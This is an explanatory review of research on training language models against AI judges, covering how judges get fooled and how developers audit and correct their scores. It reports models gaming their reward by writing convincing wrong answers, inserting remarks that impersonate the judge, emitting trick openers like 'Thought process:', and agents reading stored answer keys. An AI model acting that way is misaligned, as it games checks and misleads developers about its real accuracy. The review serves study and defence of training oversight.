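Low accuracy does not make the inflation certain either. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma 3 12B as both answerer and judge. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 65 per cent to between 81 and 86 per cent. In the other two, it ended at 60 and 64 per cent. Accuracy stayed near 24 per cent in all five. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer who saw no inflation in one run could infer little about the next. Even the two runs without inflation ended with acceptance nearly 40 points above accuracy, because the judge had been far too lenient from the beginning.

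### Twelve pairings of model and judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 against separate judges that stayed unchanged during training, instead of letting the models grade themselves. Wang first taught the models to write out solutions, after which they solved 33 and 61 per cent of 200 held-out GSM8K problems, respectively.

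Wang used eight judges, from four model families and with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in twelve pairings. Each judge read a problem and a solution and, without reasoning first, answered Yes or No to whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the judge's probability of Yes, which Wang rescaled to fit the judge's accuracy at the start. Training used group relative policy optimization for 150 to 250 steps.

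Average held-out accuracy did not rise at any check in any pairing by more than 4 points, about the margin of error with 200 problems. Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it. The results for the smaller model show how much the judge mattered. In the table, separation is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would be guessing.

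| Judge | Separation at the start | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
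| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Zhou estimates the largest possible gap between approval and accuracy from the model's accuracy before training, assuming that training doesn't change accuracy. That gives a limit of 67 points here, but under the OLMo-2 1B judge the gap reached 98 points because the model lost nearly all its accuracy while the judge accepted everything. Accuracy before training is therefore not a reliable guide to the worst case.

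Wang also ran a control with correct answers as the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were responsible for its failure to improve. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, which Wang could not distinguish from zero, so its lack of improvement may come from the short training rather than the judges. Short training does not explain its collapse under the weaker judges, because it still had 32 per cent accuracy after 150 steps of correct-answer reward.

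A developer watching the training logs could easily have missed all this, because the accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose in eleven of the twelve pairings, in one case from 23 to 47 per cent. During training a model picks each word partly at random, so its answers vary. Wang compared these random samples with the answers the model gives when it always picks the most likely word. After 50 steps under the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the larger model's random samples had become 23 points more accurate, but its most-likely-word answers had gained only 3.5 points, with an interval that included zero. Training had mostly made the random samples resemble the answers the model already tended to give, and reducing the randomness would have had much the same effect without any training.

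The Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about three children drawing pictures. Randy draws 5, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly calculated 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. Although this judge was the best of the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, it gave the solution a score of 0.82.

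A language model classified the first mistake in each of 220 accepted answers from the first eleven pairings. The most common was a faulty method, such as a missing step (127 answers), followed by arithmetic slips (54) and misread quantities (28). None of the answers relied on strange strings of characters or unusual length for approval, which a simple filter could have caught.

### Why a judge that is right on average can still fail

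Zhou's judge did separate right from wrong at first. It accepted 96.4 per cent of correct answers and 65.1 per cent of wrong ones, so correct answers earned more reward on average and one might expect them to win out eventually. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when that happens. They call the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate J. If w is the share of wrong answers, then under group relative policy optimization

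rate of change of w = −η × (J ÷ σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

where η is the learning speed and σ the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so its sign decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below. Errors in the reward slow learning down but don't reverse it unless they outweigh the correct verdicts. When Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the verdicts on programming tasks, accuracy rose and fell as the formula predicts.

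Zhou's J began at 0.313, but accuracy still did not rise. Zhou's different training algorithm could explain this, but Wang used the same algorithm as Rad and colleagues and also started with judges that scored above chance. The more likely reason is that the formula assumes that error rates stay constant, and Rad and colleagues note that in practice they may drift during training.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a judge accepts 96 per cent of correct answers, 98 per cent of neat wrong answers and 32 per cent of clumsy wrong answers. If the model writes neat and clumsy wrong answers equally often, the false-positive rate is 65 per cent, and J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the false-positive rate, is 0.31. But neat wrong answers earn slightly more reward than correct ones, so training replaces clumsy errors with neat ones. The false-positive rate then climbs towards 98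 per cent and J falls below zero. In Zhou's experiment, J fell to 0.059.

Choosing the answer that the judge rates highest has a similar effect, even without training. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judge them itself. With one program per problem, the judge overstated the pass rate on hidden unit tests by 20 percentage points. When Zhou picked the highest-rated of the 16, the judge overstated the pass rate by 59 points, while the true pass rate rose from 27 to 29 per cent. A developer makes the same kind of choice when keeping the best-rated of several versions of a helper.

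Fixed tests seem harder to exploit in this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined ordinary programming tests that let some faulty programs through, and found that training did not make the wrongly accepted programs more common, which is what the theory predicts for tests that still separate right from wrong on average. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in certain tasks. One plausible reason for the difference from Zhou's result is that unit tests run the program, and a tidy layout that can raise a model judge's score doesn't change what the code does.

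### Where a judge's rewards have raised accuracy

Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve, and a model can learn these from its own verdicts. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but checking (7 × 3) − 2 takes a moment. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge and showed the judge only the final expression, so that the model's commentary could not affect the verdict.

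With the best of four sets of judging instructions, performance improved by about 20 per cent, as much as when a program checked the answers. With the other three, the model learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, and performance suffered. The successful instructions were the most explicit. Simonds and colleagues wrote them by repeatedly revising the prompt to reduce false acceptances, which they counted using a checking program. Without such a check, a developer would have struggled to tell the good instructions from the bad.

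On simple integrals, the judge wrongly accepted about 10 per cent of wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 10 per cent of correct ones, so J was near 0.8, compared with Zhou's 0.31. Accuracy improved even though the false-positive rate rose gradually. On problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, the self-trained model scored 43 per cent, up 8 points. This is a modest result because the exam has only 20 problems. Some of the early progress in these experiments also came from learning the required answer format.

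A larger judge has produced gains in harder mathematics too. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model. They used 1,024 answers of known correctness to adjust the judge's scores to work as probabilities, so that about 80 per cent of the answers scored 0.8 should be correct. The judge never saw the answers to the training problems. Accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent, compared with 76.9 per cent for training on the answer key. The gain came from the judge, since random rewards added only 0.65 points.

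When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the model mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 when 17 per cent were correct. This fits Zhou's finding that judges overstate most when accuracy is low. The model's accuracy still rose by 1.9 points, a little less than when it was trained with the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that makes the judge. They also trained for only 100 steps, so their result doesn't show whether longer training would have exposed the judge's weaknesses.

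In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as its judge. Accuracy rose to 72.6 per cent and then declined while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over the run.

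| Experiment | Accuracy before training | With the judge's rewards | With correct-answer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, 4-billion model, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 20% | About 3 points higher |
| Wang, 1.5-billion model | 61% | No detectable gain, and losses under weak judges | 5 points higher |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | 72% | 77% | 77% |
| Kenton and colleagues | Just under 67% | 73% at best, then falling | 77% |

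The two experiments with clear gains started from the highest accuracy, and their judges were far larger or more thorough than Wang's one-word judges. Starting accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Wang's larger model started only a little lower, at 61 per cent, and showed no measurable gain from training against the judges.

Researchers knew about the rise and fall before they used language models with written instructions as judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of human opinion and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a model against one of the smaller reward models, the true score first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later work found the same curve with methods that use no separate reward model.

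A developer with an answer key can stop training when accuracy peaks. Kenton and colleagues point out that without one, the developer can't tell when that happens, because the approval score keeps rising.

### Whether a stronger judge helps

The two studies of school mathematics seem to disagree about whether more capable judges are better at resisting approving wrong answers. Zhou concludes that what matters is whether the judge forms an answer independently of the one it is shown, not how capable it is. Wang finds that better judges resist more.

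Wang measured how deeply each judge had been fooled by the share of wrong answers that it would originally have rejected but later accepted:

depth = (later false-positive rate − initial rate) ÷ (1 − initial rate)

The Qwen2.5 7B judge's acceptance of the smaller model's wrong answers rose from 16 per cent to 47 per cent, a depth of about 0.37. The Qwen2.5 1.5B judge reached a depth of 0.98. Over all twelve pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14). Larger judges did better than smaller ones from the same family.

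Judge size was a poor predictor of the depth across model families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. A developer choosing a judge should therefore use a sample of the helper's answers with known correctness to measure how well each candidate distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. This measurement predicts the outcome only roughly, and Wang's attempt to find a better predictor was inconclusive.

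One of Wang's comparisons suggests that a judge's absolute ability matters more than its advantage over the model in training. Wang compared the smaller model under the 3-billion judge with the larger model under the 7-billion judge. The 3-billion judge was about six times the size of its model and the 7-billion judge about five times, yet the 3-billion judge was half fooled 3.5 times sooner. However, twelve pairings are too few to settle the matter statistically, and Wang tested only one judge that was smaller than its model.

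Zhou's results support the same conclusion as Wang's. The judge used in training accepted 91 per cent of the trained 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers. Among judges not used in training, Qwen3 8B accepted 83 per cent and Qwen3 14B 77 per cent. The larger judges from the family did better, but 77 per cent is still very poor. Qwen3 14B had accepted only 57 per cent before the model was trained, so the model had learned errors that convince judges in general. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 57 per cent of the trained model's wrong answers, but this was because it was strict, not because it was better at spotting errors, since it also rejected about a third of the correct answers.

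The disagreement is largely about what it means for a judge to be strong. Zhou's 4-billion-parameter judge could solve nearly all the problems, yet it approved nearly all the wrong answers when it only had to score them, because scoring did not make it use what it knew. Requiring it to commit to its own answer first changed the result dramatically. Kenton and colleagues instead restricted their judge's reasoning. They switched off its step-by-step thinking and limited its replies to fifty words, and the model being trained learned to exploit it faster. This is cleaner evidence than a comparison between different models because the underlying judge stayed the same.

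A model can improve by training on the verdicts of a judge that is worse at the task. In one experiment by Simonds and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 42 per cent on the integration problems, while the model it judged scored 50 per cent before training on GPT-4o's verdicts and 67 per cent after. Checking an integral by differentiating it is much easier than finding it. For a task without such a shortcut, like judging whether a summary has left out something important, a judge that could not have done the work will probably have to rely on how the answer looks.

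A stronger judge is worth having, but it mainly reduces and delays the problem. Gao and colleagues found the same with reward models. Larger ones allowed a higher true score, but all of them could still be over-optimized.

### Harmless errors and harmful rejections

Not every error in a reward does damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by their effect on training. Overrating a bad answer is usually harmless if the model almost never writes it, because training can barely strengthen such a rare answer. It also does little harm if the inflated score is below the model's average, because training will still make the answer less likely. The judge's errors in Zhou's study were harmful because the model often wrote plausible wrong answers and the judge scored them as highly as correct ones.

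Some judging errors speed up learning. Suppose a model often writes a mediocre answer worth 0.8 and rarely writes the best answer, worth 1. Accurate rewards first make the mediocre answer more common, because training has more examples of it to reinforce. Once it dominates, the model hardly ever writes the best answer, and progress can stall for a very long time. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer a very low score, training moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified model with a single question, and in their simulations the delay grows as the best answer becomes rarer.

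They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3 1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. Giving half a point for each instruction sometimes taught the model only the easier one, whereas rewarding only full success taught both. When the two were about equally easy at first, both schemes tended to work. This suggests giving a helper no reward for safe truisms, such as telling someone that a discount lowers a price. Truisms are correct and easy to produce, so rewarding them could keep the helper from ever finding the useful hint. But withholding the reward only works if the helper already produces the useful hint sometimes.

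A strict judge can also cause problems when it applies its standard unevenly. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A judge decided which answers were correct. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned half a point and a wrong answer earned nothing. Lenient judges accepted so many answers that the models never learned to say "I don't know", so Yue and Vance raised the score an answer needed to be accepted.

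One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers that a Llama model gave about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98 per cent of the questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly, although none of them had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model got 94 per cent of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten the answers.

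The judge–truth gap would not have revealed this, because its formula subtracts false rejections from false acceptances, so one offsets the other. Yue and Vance also set each judge's threshold so that it accepted exactly as many answers as the answer key did, which makes the gap zero at the start. Under two of the four judges, the Llama model still stopped giving about 40 per cent of the former-state capitals it knew. A developer needs separate rates for false acceptances and false rejections, preferably for each kind of question.

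False acceptances behaved differently in this experiment. The models memorised the wrong answers that a judge rewarded, but only 9 per cent of the effect remained on new questions. That seems to contradict Zhou, whose judge accepted many more wrong answers on questions outside the training set. Answer length may explain the difference. A factual answer of two or three words leaves no room for style, whereas a worked solution can become neater and more assured whatever the problem. Yue and Vance did find that rewards for the form of an answer carried over. When the judge favoured long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Advice and explanations are usually longer than these factual answers, so a helper that writes them has more room to learn a convincing style that works on every task.

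## Auditing the judge and correcting its scores with checked answers

A developer who trains a helper on approval needs checked answers to tell better help from more persuasive help. Zhou's experiments suggest this procedure:

1. Set aside questions with known answers as a hidden anchor.
2. Have the untrained helper answer them, and measure how often the judge accepts its wrong answers and its correct ones.
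3. Estimate how far approval could rise without accuracy.
4. Train on the judge's verdicts, saving a version of the helper at regular intervals.
5. Run each saved version on the anchor, and measure accuracy and both error rates again.
6. Stop when approval rises without accuracy on the anchor, and go back to an earlier version.

### Building the hidden anchor

The anchor questions should resemble the ones in training, but the helper must never train on them. Zhou used GSM8K's official test questions, which have numerical answers that a program could check. Advice and explanations have no single right wording, so an expert has to check them, or the developer has to measure how well the user model performs when it uses them.

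Mistakes in the answer key can do unexpected damage. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running systems in which one model rewrites another model's instructions to raise a score. In one system, faulty software reversed some human reviewers' decisions about contract clauses. The optimising model then deleted correct legal rules from the instructions because removing them made the output agree better with the reversed labels. Such an error in a hidden anchor would distort the audit but not the training.

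Helpers that can use tools may also find the answer key. Some of Wahi's agents read answers stored in their working environment and passed every test, although their real pass rate was 68 per cent. Wahi now runs agents in isolated environments and includes a few test cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score indicates cheating.

The software that records the scores needs checking too. In an early prototype, the optimising model replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Since 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the placeholder. Recording replies without ratings as failures would have prevented this.

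### How many answers to check

For each answer, subtract the key's verdict from the judge's, counting correct as 1 and wrong as 0. The result is 1 for a false acceptance, −1 for a false rejection and 0 when they agree. The average over all answers is the judge–truth gap. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a variance formula that leads to the number of answers needed:

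n = 7.84 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

Here g is the smallest gap worth detecting and d is the share of answers on which the judge and the key disagree. The factor 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, using a test with a 5 per cent rate of false alarms. If they disagree on 30 per cent of answers and the developer wants to detect a gap of 10 percentage points,

n = 7.84 × (0.30 − 0.01) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 227

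Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 930 answers. A few dozen would be enough to detect a 51-point gap like the one Zhou found before training.

Detecting a change in the gap takes more answers than detecting the gap itself. With 227 answers, the gap has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The difference between two such audits on separate questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so a rise of 5 points may well be chance. Asking the same questions each time helps because it keeps the difficulty constant. Zhou often used a fixed set of 128 questions, on which the 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.5 per cent, compared with 20.9 per cent on all 1,319. The smaller set overstated the model's accuracy but still allowed fair comparisons between rounds of training.

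Only wrong answers can be used to estimate the judge's false-positive rate, and they may be scarce. If the helper is right 90 per cent of the time, 230 checked answers include about 23 wrong ones, and the estimated rate could be off by 20 percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then using the judge's error rates on those to decide how many more of each to include. For a judge that accepts 90 per cent of correct answers, 30 per cent of wrong ones and 30 per cent overall, the rule gives about four wrong answers for every correct one. That ratio is easy to reach when a program can sort answers using an answer key, but harder when a human expert must check each one.

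### Estimating the risk before training

Zhou proposes a risk score, the judge's false-positive rate multiplied by the helper's error rate. This nearly equals the gap between approval and accuracy before training, leaving out only the correct answers that the judge rejects. The score predicted well when Llama 3.1 8B judged its own answers. Llama accepted only 13 per cent of its wrong answers at first, and its approval later drifted away from accuracy less than Qwen's did.

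Calculating the score for the four Qwen3 models that Zhou trained on their own verdicts gives a less reassuring picture.

| Model | Error rate before training | False-positive rate before training | Risk score | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 4 billion | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 billion | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 14 billion | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

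The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest risk score because it was the strictest judge before training, but its final gap was about as large as the 4-billion model's. A judge that is strict before training is therefore weak protection if the helper makes many mistakes. The helper's error rate alone predicted the final gaps better than the risk score did.

A developer should measure the judge's error rates with the exact instructions the judge will be given in training. Zhou had Llama 3.1 8B choose the best of 16 programs for each problem. Under strict instructions, the share of chosen programs it accepted was 11 percentage points lower than the share that worked, and under lenient instructions it was 72 points higher.

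### Which weakness the helper finds first

A judge can have a serious weakness that barely affects its error rates, because the untrained helper almost never triggers it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered one when a training run collapsed. The model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no answer. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them as correct even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

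They then tested ten such replies, some of them a single punctuation mark, on a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted "Thought process:" 73 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 29 per cent and Claude 4 0.5 per cent. Newer judges can have similar weaknesses. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted a lone opening brace as the answer to 85 per cent of mathematics problems, although it rejected almost all of the other test strings.

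A weakness affects training only if the helper sometimes produces the text that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4 per cent of answers and is accepted by the judge half the time has an exposure of 5.1 rewarded answers per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.5 per cent of answers has an exposure of 1.2, even though the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time. The first pattern is the greater danger because it produces more rewarded answers.

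To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using seven judges that could see the correct answers. The model almost never produced the 14 patterns they were studying (19 cases in 174,760 answers), so they first fine-tuned most copies of it on data containing the patterns at different frequencies. They calculated each pattern's exposure before the main training began.

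The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the most frequent pattern in only two. Six further runs had just two planted patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was either less frequent or less often accepted than the other. In all six, the model exploited the pattern with higher exposure first.

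Acceptance rates alone still separated the patterns that the model later exploited from those it did not, with a score of 0.937 compared with 0.974 for exposure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The main advantage of exposure was that it identified which weakness the model would exploit first. It did not predict what happened after that, and in several runs the model later switched to another pattern that the judge accepted more often.

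All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about one time in six. Group relative policy optimization reinforces an accepted trick more strongly when the judge rejects most of the other answers, which happens more often on tasks the helper mostly fails. An empty answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, each of them has an advantage of only 0.38. In the first ten training steps, vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones, so each accepted trick counted about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems.

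The experiment used one small model with artificially planted habits. A developer can also calculate exposure only for patterns someone has thought of, and Zhou's convincing wrong answers and Wang's arithmetic slips are harder to list in advance than stray punctuation. A developer could still sort the helper's wrong answers by type of mistake and multiply each type's frequency by its acceptance rate, though Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

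### Checking during training and deciding when to stop

Lyu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often to repeat the audit. Their model had been rewarded for 234 to 804 answers that used a pattern before it clearly exploited that pattern. At five such answers a step, this would take about 50 to 160 steps, and fewer in practice because training makes the pattern more common. An audit every 100 steps could therefore come too late. Lyu and colleagues tested their model every 10 steps.

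Wahi's systems raise a warning when the score rises on training cases but not on held-out cases. For a helper, the equivalent is a rise in approval with no rise in accuracy on the anchor. Applying this rule strictly would stop many good runs. When Zhou rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose by only about 3 points. An audit of 230 answers has a margin of error of about 5 points at that level of accuracy, so it could easily miss such an improvement.

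It's safer to watch whether the gap is growing. Even a small audit would detect growth as large as that in Zhou's main experiment, which was over 20 points. But if each audit has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, ten independent audits have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited only if its share of accepted wrong answers had risen by at least 5 points in two consecutive tests. A similar condition would suit a stopping rule.

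Changes in answer length can be an extra warning, but not a reliable one. In the three runs where Gemma 3 12B's approval of its own answers became inflated, the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14 per cent to 40–44 per cent. In the two runs without inflation, the share ended at 12 and 23 per cent. But the wrong answers that Qwen3 learned to pass off as correct became shorter.

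After stopping, the developer can return to the saved version with the highest accuracy on the anchor. That version's score will be slightly too high, because choosing the best of many noisy results favours lucky ones. A second set of checked questions, unused until then, gives a fairer estimate.

### Correcting the judge's score

Once a developer knows the judge's error rates, simple algebra can turn an acceptance rate into an estimate of accuracy:

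estimated accuracy = (acceptance − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 71.6 per cent of all answers, 65.1 per cent of the wrong ones and 96.4 per cent of the correct ones:

(0.716 − 0.651) ÷ (0.964 − 0.651) = 0.065 ÷ 0.313 = 0.21

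This matches the true accuracy of 20.9 per cent. After training, the judge accepted 93.8 per cent. Using the old error rates gives

(0.938 − 0.651) ÷ 0.313 = 0.92

when the true accuracy was 20 per cent. As Lee and colleagues show, the formula still works if the helper becomes more or less accurate, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Here training had raised the false-positive rate.

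Measuring the rates again solves this problem but makes the result sensitive to small errors. After training, the difference between the true- and false-positive rates was only 0.059. Dividing by such a small number turns an error of one point in the acceptance rate into an error of 17 points in the result. Zhou published the new error rates for one of three runs, and combining them with the acceptance rate averaged over all three gives an accuracy of 54 per cent. If the judge accepted wrong answers as often as correct ones, the formula would divide by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists as an assumption that the true-positive rate is higher than the false-positive rate.

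Prediction-powered inference avoids the division. It takes the judge's acceptance rate on a large set of answers and subtracts the judge–truth gap found in a smaller checked sample:

estimated accuracy = acceptance on all answers − gap on the checked answers

Before training, this gives 0.716 − 0.507 = 0.209. Reusing the old sample after training gives 0.43, which is closer to the truth than 0.92 but still more than double it. So the checked answers have to come from the current version of the helper. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of the method also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people check. A developer who checks mainly the suspicious answers would break that assumption.

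Chen and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates are more precise than those from the Rogan–Gladen formula. Neither method helps much when the judge is poor. Their variance formulas show this for Zhou's judge before training, assuming the developer has 200 checked answers and a very large number of unchecked ones.

| Method | 95 per cent margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction by error rates | ±19 points |
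| Prediction-powered estimate | ±7 points |
| Prediction-powered estimate that gives a weak judge less weight | ±5 points |
| The 200 checked answers alone, without the judge | ±6 points |

The judge's verdicts on thousands of other answers add almost nothing, and the two simpler methods do worse than ignoring those verdicts. A good judge helps more. If it accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones, and half the answers are correct, a prediction-powered estimate needs only 40 per cent as many checked answers as an estimate of the same precision made from checked answers alone.

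Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena and found none good enough for the paper's correction to beat the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. In one example, about 200 checked answers produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but this case is favourable because the estimated accuracy is zero and the interval can't extend below it. The intervals on the Arena data were 18 to 27 points wide.

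Reusing a judge's error rates from another model is also risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in points | 95 per cent interval |
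|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered estimate with separate samples | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates made the comparison worse and favored the weaker model with high confidence. Only the prediction-powered estimate identified the better model, and it tripled the lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims when those rates differ. For this purpose, a helper before training and the same helper after training should count as two models.

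Some researchers still reuse error rates from a different sample because they lack data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a model's judgements about pairs of human-written reviews with error rates from a sample that contained no such pairs. It describes the assumption that the rates carry over as "plausible but untested".

### Why a corrected score does not change the incentive

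Replacing the raw score with the corrected one would not change training under group relative policy optimization, because the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose the judge accepts two of four answers, so the raw rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Applying the correction with Zhou's error rates turns each 1 into 1.12 and each 0 into −2.08. Both sets of rewards give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1.

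The correction estimates how many accepted answers are wrong but doesn't identify them. Every accepted answer gets the same corrected score, so a convincing mistake still gets the same reward as a correct answer. Subtracting the average gap also doesn't affect what the helper learns, because it shifts every score by the same amount. The checked answers can change what the helper learns only if they change the rewards of particular answers relative to others.

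### Adjusting students' ratings

Researchers have also proposed statistical corrections for student evaluations. Ayllón, Lefgren and colleagues (2025), in *‘Sorting’ Out Gender Discrimination and Disadvantage*, studied 263,460 ratings of 2,902 teachers at the University of Girona in Spain. Some students rate every teacher generously and others rate every teacher harshly, so a teacher's average depends partly on who enrols. They estimated each student's generosity by comparing students' ratings of the same teachers, with separate estimates for male and female teachers. The adjustment is then

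adjusted rating = average rating − average generosity of the students who gave it

Students differed a good deal in generosity. A student one standard deviation more generous than average rated the same teacher 0.34 standard deviations higher. On average, estimates from 2015 to 2020 predicted students' generosity in 2021 almost exactly. Among female teachers with the least generous students, 29.4 per cent were rated in the bottom quarter, compared with 17.3 per cent of those with the most generous students. The adjustment removed this difference. It worked less well in some other years and at a university in Colombia.

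This makes ratings fairer between teachers but still rewards lenient grading. If a teacher gives everyone high grades and all the students respond with higher ratings, the statistical model attributes the rise to the teacher. Ayllón and colleagues use grades only as a control in a separate comparison of men's and women's ratings.

A university could also subtract the amount that high grades typically add to ratings. At Wellesley, each tenth of a grade point was associated with about 0.065 rating points, so a teacher whose class averaged 0.3 grade points above the norm would lose about 0.2 rating points. This would reduce the incentive to grade leniently, but it would also penalise teachers whose students had earned high grades by learning more. With a common exam, the university could adjust only for the part of the grades that exam results don't explain.

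Nobody appears to have shown that either adjustment improves teaching. Ayllón and colleagues had no measure of learning, so they could test only whether their estimates predicted later ratings. They also point out that student evaluations would have little value if universities had reliable measures of what teachers achieve. Likewise, a developer who can easily check every answer has no reason to train a helper on approval.

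Adjusting for generosity is also less useful for helpers than for teachers. When one frozen judge scores all the answers to a question, its overall generosity raises every score equally, and the training algorithm subtracts it. The adjustment could matter if a developer compared helpers rated by different user models.

### Using checked answers to change the reward

A developer can retrain the judge on the mistakes an audit finds. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as a wrong answer. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned two judges. The new judges accepted almost none of the empty replies used in the test, even though none of those replies were in the training data. The larger judge still accepted a lone comma on about 5 per cent of one set of general questions. The smaller one agreed with human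 graders as well as before, so it had not simply become stricter.

This is good evidence that retraining can remove a known kind of weakness. It doesn't show that the judge would withstand a helper that keeps searching for new weaknesses, or that the method would work for plausible wrong answers, which are harder to collect than first sentences.

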